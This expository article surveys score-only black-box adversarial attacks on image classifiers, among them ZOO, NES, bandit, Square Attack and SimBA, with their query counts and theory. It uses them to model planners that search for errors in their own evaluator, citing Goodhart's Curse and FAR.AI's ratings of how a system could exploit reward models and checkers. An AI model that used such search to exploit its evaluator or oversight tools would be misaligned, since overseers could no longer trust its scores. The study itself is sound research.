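# Score-only black-box attacks as a model of optimizers that see only evaluator outputs

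## What a score-only attack is and why planners are compared to it

A score-only attack is a method for finding inputs that a machine learning model misjudges. The attacker submits an input, reads the numbers the model returns, alters the input slightly and resubmits it, without looking inside the model. Security researchers usually call these "score-based black-box attacks". They have developed them mainly against image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and have carefully recorded how often the attacks work and how many submissions they take.

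Many systems that were not built as attackers use a similar procedure. A planner generates options, has an evaluator score them and acts on a high-scoring one. The evaluator is a function, usually a trained model, that rates each option, as a chess program rates a position. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argue that such a planner is in effect attacking its own evaluator. If they are right, the records of attacks on image classifiers give a rough idea of how much search it takes before a planner settles on an option that its evaluator wrongly rates highly. How well those records apply to planners depends on how closely the two procedures match.

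### Adversarial examples and access to the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a model misjudges it, usually by too little to alter the right answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint noise to a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The label went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, with no change that a person could see, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. The noise moved each colour value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

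Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose part of a model sums $n$ input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every input shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, it rises by 10.5, although no single input changes visibly. Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 0.03, because roughly half of the shifts would lower it. The attacker therefore needs to find the right direction for each input, and how hard that is depends on their access to the model.

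Goodfellow's team had white-box access, meaning they knew the full network and could compute its gradient, the rates at which its output changes with each input value. The gradient immediately gave them the direction in which to change the input. An attacker with score-only access sees the scores but not the weights or the gradient. An attacker with verdict-only access sees only a decision, such as the top label or an accept or reject, without a score.

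Commercial services already covered this range in 2018. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which returned a probability for any picture, and Google Photos, which attached labels without scores. Google Cloud Vision fell in between. It returned confidence scores for a varying number of top labels, and the scores did not add up to one. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, sorts them by how much information each submission returns and by whether the attacker can make trial submissions at all. A malware writer, for example, may have no way to test against a victim's filter beforehand, and so has to work on a substitute model and hope that the result transfers, which is a different problem from searching by score.

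### The attack as an optimization problem

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the task in the form that most of the field uses. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct class, and $f_k(x')$ the score that the model gives class $k$ for an altered image $x'$. The attacker tries to make the margin

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

as small as possible while keeping $\lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \epsilon$. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival. If "panda" scores 0.70 and "gibbon" 0.20, the margin is 0.50. Once it drops below zero, a wrong class has come out on top and the attack has succeeded.

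The limit $\epsilon$ caps the distance between the original image and the attacker's altered version. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A common $\ell_\infty$ limit is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Without a limit, the attacker could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would be correct.

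An attack of this form is untargeted, since any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and tries to raise its score above all the others. Ilyas and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, and the service labelled a picture that still looks like a group of skiers as "dog", with a score of 91%.

A query is one submission of an input and the answer it returns. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets out the usual rules, under which the attacker has a budget of $n$ queries and wins only by finding an image with a negative margin before the budget runs out. Queries are a better unit than search steps because some methods use dozens of queries to choose the next step.

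### How researchers count

The success rate is the share of attempts that find an adversarial example within the query limit, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that limit. Ilyas and colleagues allow their score-only attack up to a million queries per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues treat 10,000 as standard, while Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) stop at 1,000 in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

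Alongside the success rate, papers report the average or the median number of queries, which can differ widely. When Andriushchenko's team attacked the classifier Inception v3, the average was 197 queries and the median was 24, because a minority of hard images took most of the queries.

These averages can mislead because they usually count only successful attacks. Javeri and colleagues tested a defence that distorts the returned scores to mislead the search. On small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, the defence cut one attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%. The average number of queries also fell, from 112 to 11, because the harder images dropped out of the average and left those that needed very few queries. When each failed attempt is counted at its full 1,000 queries, the defence raises the number of queries per adversarial example from about 119 to about 2,270.

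Averaging queries only over the images where each attack succeeded can reverse a comparison between two attacks. Under an $\ell_2$ limit on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival method 651, but the rival failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages over the images on which all the compared attacks had succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and the rival 647.

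### The planner as the same loop

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a software library that includes 29 query-based attacks, reduces them all to one pipeline. The program picks a starting point, then repeatedly queries the model, generates a change and checks whether to accept it, until the attack reaches its goal. The attacks differ mostly in their proposal distribution, the rule for drawing the next option to try.

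A program that draws up maintenance schedules for a factory might start with a workable schedule, swap two jobs and use an evaluator to predict the month's output under the new version. It keeps the swap if the prediction went up, then repeats the process. The parts of this program correspond to those of a score-only attack as follows.

| Score-only attack | Planner | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
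| Attacked model | Evaluator | A classifier returns a score for each class; an evaluator often returns a single number |
| Starting image | Current plan | The attack starts from an input that the model judges correctly; nothing guarantees this for a plan |
| Change to some pixels | Revised or new plan | A planner may draw its proposals from a model trained on sensible plans |
| Epsilon limit | Constraints on the plan, such as money, time and permitted actions | The epsilon limit holds the right answer fixed; plans within the constraints can be better or worse |
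| Query | One evaluation of a plan | The prices differ widely |
| Query limit | Time or computing power set aside for planning | A planner that runs out still acts on its best option so far |
| Negative margin, which ends the attack | No natural end point | The attack stops at the first misjudgement; a planner can go on looking for a higher score |

Both columns describe adaptive search, in which the program uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. Some planners instead use best-of-$n$ selection, drawing $n$ options independently and keeping the one with the highest score. The table still applies to them, except that they have no current plan to revise.

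Of all the rows, the one on the epsilon limit matters most for the comparison. Let $S(x)$ be the score of an option and $V(x)$ its true value, meaning how good it is by the standard that the designers wanted the evaluator to track. The evaluator error is the difference, $E(x) = S(x) - V(x)$, so

$$S(x) = V(x) + E(x).$$

An attacker who stays within the epsilon limit searches a region where $V$ does not change. The picture still shows a panda, so any increase in the "gibbon" score is error. In the factory, $V$ varies between schedules, so a higher score may mean either a better schedule or an exploit, which is an option whose high score comes mainly from evaluator error. An example is a schedule that puts every inspection on the last night of the month, a pattern absent from the evaluator's training data. The planner receives only the sum of $V$ and the error, and nothing in the loop separates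 them.

### The claim under test

The strongest form of the claim is that by maximizing a flawed evaluator's score, a planner searches for the evaluator's errors, even though nobody intends an attack. *Goodhart's Curse*, a LessWrong page named after Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, argues that the planner looks for options with very high scores, and options with large upward errors are over-represented among them. This holds even if the evaluator is right on average about each option.

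The page illustrates the point with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the evaluator's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest of the five noisier estimates is usually far above $10. Selecting by score therefore favours the options with the least accurate estimates. The winner's expected error also grows with the number of options, so the page infers that the problem will be worse for more capable systems, which search larger spaces.

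*Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has yet written out the exact conditions convincingly, and it gives a case where choosing the highest score works well. If true value and score are positively correlated and jointly normal, the option with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. Its true value will probably fall short of its score and yet be very good. Overestimation alone therefore doesn't establish the strong claim, which requires errors large enough, and easy enough to reach, to outweigh real differences in value. Alignment writers disagree about whether real planners search toward such errors at all.

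In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI applied this reasoning to specific proposals. It observed that most plans for aligning a powerful main system rely on helper models to train or check that system. FAR.AI ranked the helpers' exposure by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit them. Ability depends on computing power and on knowledge of the helper, which ranges from a general idea of how the checks work, to query access, to possession of the weights and code.

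FAR.AI rated reward models, helpers whose scores serve as the training signal for the main system, as high risk, with medium ability to exploit them and high incentive to do so. It rated auditing tools as low to medium risk, since a main system cannot practise against them by trial and error. When a model improves its answers by consulting copies of itself, FAR.AI rated the ability to exploit as high, because the model may know its own weak points, but the incentive as low and the overall risk as medium. These grades are subjective, as FAR.AI states, but they imply that risk depends at least as much on what the search rewards as on access. "Incentive" does not require a scheming model, since FAR.AI notes that the adversary may be just stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights during training.

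FAR.AI also defends the premise that evaluators have errors worth finding. Its researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves, and the weakness remained when that search covered 10 million positions. This is good evidence that serious errors can persist in a very strong evaluator. But the researchers trained the opponent specifically to beat KataGo, so the result is poor evidence that a planner would find such errors by accident.

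### What a query costs

Suya and colleagues give three reasons why queries are scarce for an outside attacker: the service may cap the rate of requests, each request may cost money, and many near-identical images may arouse suspicion. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 calls in 2018, after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Their score-only attack needed a median of 11,550 queries to force a chosen wrong label on a standard classifier, which would cost about $28 at that rate.

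Each query a planner makes takes one run of its evaluator, with no fee and no defender who might be alerted. The most similar attack is one Suya et al. mention in passing, in which the attacker has the model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave. They can query it as often as they like but can't read its weights.

The computing time required still varies widely. If a small network scores a plan in a hundredth of a second, a million evaluations take under three hours on one processor. If the evaluator is a large language model that spends ten seconds on each plan, they take almost 116 days, unless many copies run in parallel. Planners that must first simulate each plan's consequences need time for that too. Some planners can avoid most of this computation because the evaluator's weights are on the same computer and they can compute gradients through them. These planners have white-box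 access, so query counts from score-only attacks would overstate how much searching they need to do.

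## Estimating a gradient from scores

A searcher who cannot compute an evaluator's gradient can still estimate it by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the score changes. Much of the early work on score-only attacks used this method. It also shows most clearly how the number of queries depends on the size of the input.

### Finite differences

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "gibbon" score of 0.2. The attacker raises the red value of one pixel by 0.0001 and gets back 0.200003, then lowers it by 0.0001 from the original and gets 0.199999. The two scores differ by 0.000004 over a distance of 0.0002, so the slope is 0.02. This calculation is a finite difference. For a score function $f$, a small step $h$ and a direction $v$, the slope along $v$ is

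$$\frac{f(x + hv) - f(x - hv)}{2h}$$

up to an error that shrinks with $h^2$. If $v$ changes a single colour value, the result is one entry of the gradient, and the attacker repeats the measurement for every other colour value. A one-sided version replaces the second query with the score of the unaltered image, which the attacker needs only once. That nearly halves the cost but gives a less accurate slope.

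The step can't be arbitrarily small. In the example, a service that rounded its scores to four decimals would return 0.2000 both times, and the attacker would measure a slope of zero.

The main difficulty is the number of entries in the gradient. The classifier Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 coordinates. A full two-sided estimate needs two queries per coordinate, or 536,406 in total. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is about three hours for one gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

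### ZOO and its shortcuts

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences practical by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The attack is named after zeroth-order optimization, which uses only a function's values. It picks 128 colour values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and picks again. It uses the logarithms of the scores because a confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, so the raw scores of the others hardly change.

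For large images, Chen and colleagues added three shortcuts. The attack searches for a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern of noise and enlarges it to full size, so it has only 3,072 values to find. Noise that coarse may not be able to produce an adversarial example, so on hard images the attack moves on to grids of 64 and then 128 pixels a side. On these finer grids, it favours regions where the noise is already strong, since the main object usually matters more than the corners.

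The untargeted attack, using only the coarse grid and at most 384,000 queries per image, made Inception v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The changes were about three times as large as those of a strong white-box attack, but still invisible to a person.

Chen's team also tried a deliberately hard target, making the classifier call a bagel a grand piano, a label it initially gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without the move from coarse to fine grids, and it took about 2,000 rounds longer without the preference for important regions. The test used a single image, but it suggests how much the method depended on these shortcuts.

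### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues changed all 268,203 pixel values at once, in a random direction, instead of measuring pixels one at a time. They measured the slope of the score along that direction and averaged over many directions. They took the estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods that try random variations of a current solution and move towards the ones that score well.

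The attacker draws a direction $u_i$ by picking every coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One query goes to the image shifted a little way along $u_i$, and another to the image shifted equally far the opposite way. The difference between the two scores sets the weight of that direction, so a direction that raised the score counts for and one that lowered it counts against. After $n$ directions the estimate is

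$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i) \big]\, u_i .$$

Here $f$ is the score of the attacker's target class, and $\sigma$, set to 0.001, controls the size of the shift. The pairing matters because it cancels the score of the unaltered image. If that score is 0.2, unpaired queries would give every direction a weight of about 0.2 whichever way the score moved, and the useful differences would be hard to detect. The choice of distribution matters much less, according to *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018).

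The attack then takes a projected sign step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big( x_t + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g) \big).$$

The update keeps only the sign of each entry of $\hat g$ and moves every colour value up or down by the same amount $\eta$, here 0.01. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original photograph.

Ilyas's team ran this attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class and a limit of 0.05 on the change to any colour value. It succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute one full two-sided gradient. The attack could see all class scores; attackers who see less need many more queries.

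### Why a poor estimate is enough

The gradient estimates behind that result were very inaccurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To calculate it, take a true gradient $g$ of length 1 and assume that the slope stays constant over the small shifts. Each direction then contributes $(u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$ to the average. The part of this that lies along $g$ is 1 on average, but the average squared length of the whole contribution is $d+2$, because $u_i$ spreads over all $d$ dimensions. Averaging $n$ contributions leaves the useful part at 1 and brings the squared length down to $(n+d+1)/n$. The cosine is the useful part divided by the length:

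$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}} .$$

With 50 directions and 268,203 dimensions, this gives a cosine of 0.0137, or an angle of 89.2 degrees. The estimate is about 73 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it is noise. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem that implies almost the same value, $\sqrt{n/(n+d-1)}$, for random directions of fixed length. *QEBA* (2020) derives an upper bound that also grows with $\sqrt{n/d}$ for attackers who learn only which side of a decision boundary each query falls on.

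If all entries of the gradient were equally large, a cosine of 0.0137 would mean that about 50.5% of the signs in the estimate were right, or about 135,600 right and 132,600 wrong. With random guessing, the difference between those counts would typically be about 500 in either direction. Here it would be about 2,900 in favor of the right signs, so a step that follows the estimate should usually raise the score a little.

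These small gains accumulate because the errors largely cancel. Suppose that each step has length $r$ and cosine $c$, and that the gradient stays the same. After $T$ steps the useful parts have added up to $Tcr$. The errors point in unrelated directions, so like a random walk they have carried the image only about $r\sqrt{T}$ away. The cosine of the whole displacement is therefore about $c\sqrt{T}$, as long as that is small. At 100 queries per step, the median attack took about 115 steps, which raises the cosine from 0.0137 to roughly 0.15. (The paper is ambiguous about whether a step used 50 directions or 25. With 25 the estimates are worse but the steps twice as many, and the total comes out the same.)

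An untargeted attack can often succeed in one step even when about 40% of the signs in its gradient estimate are wrong. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) set a random 20% of the signs correctly and left the rest to chance. About half of the random signs are right by luck, so about 60% were right in total. A single step of 0.05 with these signs made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images.

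The same researchers measured how much the gradient changes during an NES attack. Gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9, and they remained correlated even for steps as long as the whole permitted change. If the gradient changed direction sharply every few steps, the gains would not add up in this way. The calculation also leaves out the projection, which loses some progress, and the momentum in the NES attack, which carries earlier estimates forward.

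### Using what is already known about the gradient

For an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, NES is close to the best possible estimator. Slopes along $n$ directions reveal on average a share $n/d$ of the gradient's squared length, and the squared cosine between the NES estimate and the true gradient, $n/(n+d+1)$, is only slightly lower. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry reach the same conclusion by relating NES to least squares. Their bound is too loose to prove it for an image-sized problem, but the calculation above supports it. Any further reduction in queries has to come from priors, meaning information about the gradient that the attacker has before making any queries.

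The bandit attack uses two regularities in gradients. Gradients at successive steps are similar, so the attack carries its last estimate forward instead of starting again. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so it treats each 6-by-6 tile as one unit, which divides the number of unknowns by 36. At each step, the attack makes two queries to compare two slight variations of its estimate. It shifts the estimate towards the better variation, then moves the image along the estimate. The attack is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the move they made.

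Against Inception v3, with at most 10,000 queries, the results for untargeted attacks were as follows.

| Limit on the change | Method | Failure rate | Average queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Bandit, both priors | 4.6% | 703 |
| $\ell_2$ | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| $\ell_2$ | Bandit, both priors | 15.5% | 999 |

But on another classifier, VGG16, the bandit attack failed more often than NES under the $\ell_2$ limit (17.2% against 11.6%), although its settings had not been tuned for that network.

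*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) combined random directions with coarse noise. Its attack measures one random direction per step, so each estimate is even less accurate than one from NES. On 50 targeted ImageNet attacks, it always succeeded and needed about 14,200 queries on average, while ZOO succeeded 76% of the time and needed 2.2 million. Both attacks searched the same coarse grid, with about 1.15% of the full image's dimensions, so the grid can't explain the difference.

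The grid was still essential. When Tu and colleagues ran their attack in the full ImageNet dimension, it did not succeed within 200,000 queries. On datasets of much smaller images, the coarse grid saved only 35 to 40% of the queries. A trained network that generated the noise needed about 13,500 queries, barely fewer than plain enlargement.

Cheng and colleagues took their prior from a second classifier whose gradient they could compute. That gradient needs to resemble the target's only slightly to be useful. With 50 random directions in 268,203 dimensions, their formula for weighing it against random queries relies entirely on the second classifier once the cosine between the two gradients reaches about 0.019. A planner with access to the weights of an older or smaller version of its evaluator could have such a prior, which might make most of the queries unnecessary.

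Attacks that skip gradient estimation altogether, such as Square Attack, have since brought the counts down further.

### How the cost grows with dimension

Optimization theory gives a more general estimate of how many extra steps a method needs when it has no gradient. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) studies convex functions, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. To come within $\tau$ of the lowest value, a method that uses noisy gradients needs on the order of $1/\tau^2$ steps, while a method that uses two function values per step needs on the order of $d/\tau^2$. Duchi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method using two values per step can avoid the factor $d$. Taking more values per step reduces the number of steps but not the total number of queries.

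This result relies on both values in a pair sharing the same random disturbance, which then largely cancels when the searcher subtracts one from the other. If each answer has fresh noise, the noise doesn't cancel, and dividing by a small $h$ magnifies it. If each score has an independent error of 0.001 and $h$ is also 0.001, the measured slope is off by about 0.7, far more than the slope of 0.02 in the gibbon example. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) uses this effect as a defence, and its random changes to the model's outputs made both ZOO and the NES attack fail.

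Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, settled how much fresh noise costs for an especially favourable class of functions. Strongly convex functions curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The parameter $\beta > 2$ describes how smooth they are. The necessary and sufficient number of queries grows as

$$d^2\, \tau^{-\beta/(\beta-1)} .$$

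Smoother functions need fewer queries to reach high accuracy, since the exponent on $1/\tau$ falls from near 2 towards 1 as $\beta$ rises, but the $d^2$ factor stays the same. For an image-sized problem, $d^2$ is about 72 billion, and with far fewer queries than that, the worst-case error hardly improves.

Neither theorem applies directly to a neural evaluator. Its scores have many peaks and valleys, so they are not convex, and the search is no longer guaranteed to get near the global optimum. Tu and colleagues note that the same dependence on $d$ holds for non-convex functions, but there the search is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero. A score confined between 0 and 1 also cannot be strongly convex over an unbounded space, because strongly convex functions grow without limit. Many networks are also piecewise linear, with slopes that jump where the pieces meet.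 The result from Zhang's team excludes such jumps, while the one from Duchi's team allows them with an extra logarithmic factor in the bound.

Other departures from the theory help the searcher. A network with fixed weights normally returns the same score for the same input, so the $d^2$ growth in queries caused by fresh noise does not arise. It may arise when the evaluator is a language model that samples its reasoning, or a simulation with random events, but a planner that can reuse the same random numbers for both members of a pair still avoids it. The lower bounds also describe functions chosen to be as hard as possible, whereas image gradients have regularities that the bandit attack uses. Finally, an attack can stop at the first misjudgement instead of continuing to the optimum, which is how the NES attack could finish with a median of 11,550 queries, about $d/23$.

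### What this implies for planners with many options

A planner might set 1,000 continuous quantities, such as the hours and budgets of a large factory. Trying every combination of ten values for each would take $10^{1000}$ queries. A full two-sided gradient estimate takes 2,000 queries, so a hundred steps take 200,000. That is about 33 minutes if the evaluator takes a hundredth of a second per plan, or about 23 days if it takes ten seconds. Doubling the number of quantities doubles these times. The planner may need far fewer queries if it varies groups of quantities together, as the coarse-grid attacks do with pixels.

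So a large option space does not by itself protect an evaluator from being searched. The number of queries needed to climb the score grows with the dimension, but not exponentially, provided that the score varies smoothly enough for small changes to show which direction raises it. Suppose instead that an exploit scores highly only when 100 quantities all fall within the right tenth of their ranges, and that the score is flat everywhere else. A search then has no slope to follow, and a random plan hits the exploit with probability $10^{-100}$. An evaluator can have serious errors of this kind that a gradient search will almost never reach.

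Many plans also can't be changed by small amounts. A planner either swaps two jobs in a schedule or leaves them in place, and a program with one altered instruction may behave quite differently. Finite differences are of little use for such plans, so the planner has to compare whole alternatives.

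## Random search: keeping changes that raise the score

In random search, the attacker's program makes a random change to its current option and keeps the change only if the score improves, like the factory program that swaps two jobs. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the method to Rastrigin's 1963 work. Their Square Attack, published in 2019, used random search to find adversarial examples with far fewer queries than the gradient-estimating attacks of the time.

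### How Square Attack works

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attack begins by laying vertical stripes, one pixel wide, over the photograph. In each stripe it shifts the red, green and blue values up or down by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$, picking the direction for each colour at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a square at a random position in the picture.
2. For each colour, it picks up or down at random and moves every value in the square to that end of its permitted range.
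3. It submits the new picture, which costs one query.
4. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the new picture. Otherwise it returns to the previous one.

In symbols, with $L$ for the margin, $\delta_t$ for the random change and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the same projection as in the NES attack,

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \Pi_\epsilon(x_t + \delta_t) & \text{if } L(\Pi_\epsilon(x_t + \delta_t)) < L(x_t), \\ x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

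The change $\delta_t$ is $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ inside the square and zero elsewhere. The projection then clips each colour value to its allowed range, so almost all of the values are always at one end of their range.

The squares start at 5% of the image's area. The attack halves that area eight times on a fixed schedule, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. On a 299-by-299-pixel image, the side of the square shrinks from 67 pixels to 4.

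The attack uses only whether the margin rose or fell, not by how much. It would therefore keep the same changes under any two evaluators that ranked all options in the same order.

### Why squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues derive a bound that explains why the choice of random changes matters. Suppose that the margin is smooth, that the changes average out to zero and that there is no projection. The expected fall in the margin from one query is then at least

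$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\langle \nabla L, \delta \rangle| \;-\; \tfrac{C}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2 ,$$

where $C$ describes how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. The first term is the typical overlap between the random change and the gradient. The second is a penalty for large changes, which is a reason to shrink the squares as the attack proceeds. A proposal distribution that happens to overlap more with the gradient makes faster progress, even though the attack never computes the gradient.

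Squares of one colour align well with the gradients of image classifiers because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, a pattern the bandit attack had already exploited. In a 50-by-50-pixel square where all 2,500 gradient entries for a colour are equal, a uniform shift adds up all 2,500 effects. If the attack instead chose a direction at random for each pixel, most of the effects would cancel, leaving a total equal to about 40 of them.

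The shape matters because the first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A change can affect this sum most when it covers the whole patch under the filter. Andriushchenko's team prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square covers the most whole patches. With 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 whole patches and a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14. Thirty-six scattered pixels would usually contain none.

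### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. They repeated it with the change to each pixel limited to 4/255, less than a third of the usual 0.05, because the stripes and squares are visible at 0.05.

| Classifier | Failure rate at 0.05 | Average queries | Median queries | Failure rate at 4/255 | Average queries | Median queries |
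|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.3% | 652 | 213 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 0.5% | 424 | 115 |

A median of 1 means that on VGG-16 the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures. In the same comparison, the bandit attack averaged 957, 727 and 394 queries on the three classifiers at the 0.05 limit.

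These low figures are for untargeted attacks, which are easier. A planner tries to raise one particular number, which is closer to a targeted attack. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko's team had the search judge changes only by the log-probability of the chosen class. All the targeted attacks on Inception v3 succeeded within 100,000 queries at the 0.05 limit, with an average of 4,584 and a median of 2,859. That average is about 23 times the untargeted one, but the median is about a quarter of the 11,550 queries that the NES attack needed.

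### How much of the efficiency is prior knowledge

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested what the squares and stripes contribute by replacing them one at a time in attacks on ResNet-50. Every version succeeded on every picture, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed per query | Direction of the change | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
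| Scattered | Same throughout each colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same throughout each colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same throughout each colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same throughout each colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The first and last rows have the same start and the same rule for keeping changes. They differ only in the proposal distribution, which lowers the average from 401 to 73, a factor of 5.5. Chance can't account for this, since ten repetitions of the full attack with different random seeds gave averages of 72 with a standard deviation of 2. The stripes matter less, lowering the average from 91 to 73, although they more than halve the median.

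Much of the attack's efficiency therefore comes from what its designers already knew about convolutional networks in general, rather than about ResNet-50 in particular. An attacker can have this knowledge before making any queries.

The mathematical guarantee adds little to this practical knowledge. Andriushchenko's team could prove that random search approaches a point of zero gradient only for the version that uses separate directions inside the square, which needs 153 queries on average. They could not prove it for the version that needs 73, because some gradient patterns, such as certain fine alternating ones, cancel exactly when the change is uniform across the square.

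But prior knowledge explains only part of the success. When the attack changed scattered pixels in separate directions, it still needed only 401 queries on average for an input of 150,528 colour values, fewer than the bandit attack's 727. Even a fairly crude search can therefore find this classifier's errors easily.

The 401 figure is the better guide to a planner whose designers chose its changes for reasons other than how sensitive the evaluator is to them. The factory program, for example, swaps two jobs because the result is still a workable schedule. Even 401 may be too low for such a planner, since the crude version kept other choices that suit an attack, such as pushing every value to its limit.

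### Fixed directions and populations

SimBA (Guo et al., 2019) also keeps changes that help, but takes them from a fixed list of directions at right angles to one another. A direction may be a single pixel or a wave pattern across the image. The attack adds a small step along a direction and, if that doesn't help, tries subtracting it. It never reuses a direction, so it cannot undo an early step that later turns out to be unhelpful. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, in attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit, SimBA's success rate stopped rising once the accumulated change reached the limit.

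SimBA's choice of score is another weakness, because it lowers the probability of the correct class without regard to which wrong class gains. The image moves towards one wrong class and then another, which Tariolle and Yger (2026) call class drift in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. On ResNet-50, with a limit of 8/255, SimBA succeeded on 43% of 100 images. When they made it commit early to whichever wrong class was then leading, it succeeded on 70%. Committing to a random wrong class reduced the rate to 14%.

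Square Attack has the same problem if it follows only the correct class's probability. On the same classifier, with up to 15,000 queries, it succeeded on 85% of images when it followed that probability and on 98.7% when it followed the margin, which always includes the strongest rival.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates instead of one. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts with many noisy copies of the original picture and scores them all. The best copy passes unchanged into the next generation. To make each of the others, the program picks two parents, favouring high scorers, takes each colour value from one parent or the other, and adds random noise within the permitted limit. On Inception v3, GenAttack needed about 237 times fewer queries than ZOO.

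Keeping a population uses more queries per round, because the attack has to score every member, but it also lets the search combine useful changes found separately. A factory planner could similarly take the Monday shifts from one schedule and the Tuesday shifts from another, as long as the combination still works.

### Proposals learned from earlier scores

The squares in Square Attack took skill to design, but a proposal distribution can also be learned. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced the fixed schedule with two small neural networks, one that sets the size of each square and one that sets its colour. Both take as input the number of queries so far and the success rate of recent changes. The researchers trained the networks with white-box access to one classifier of small CIFAR-10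 images, then used them to attack other classifiers using only scores.

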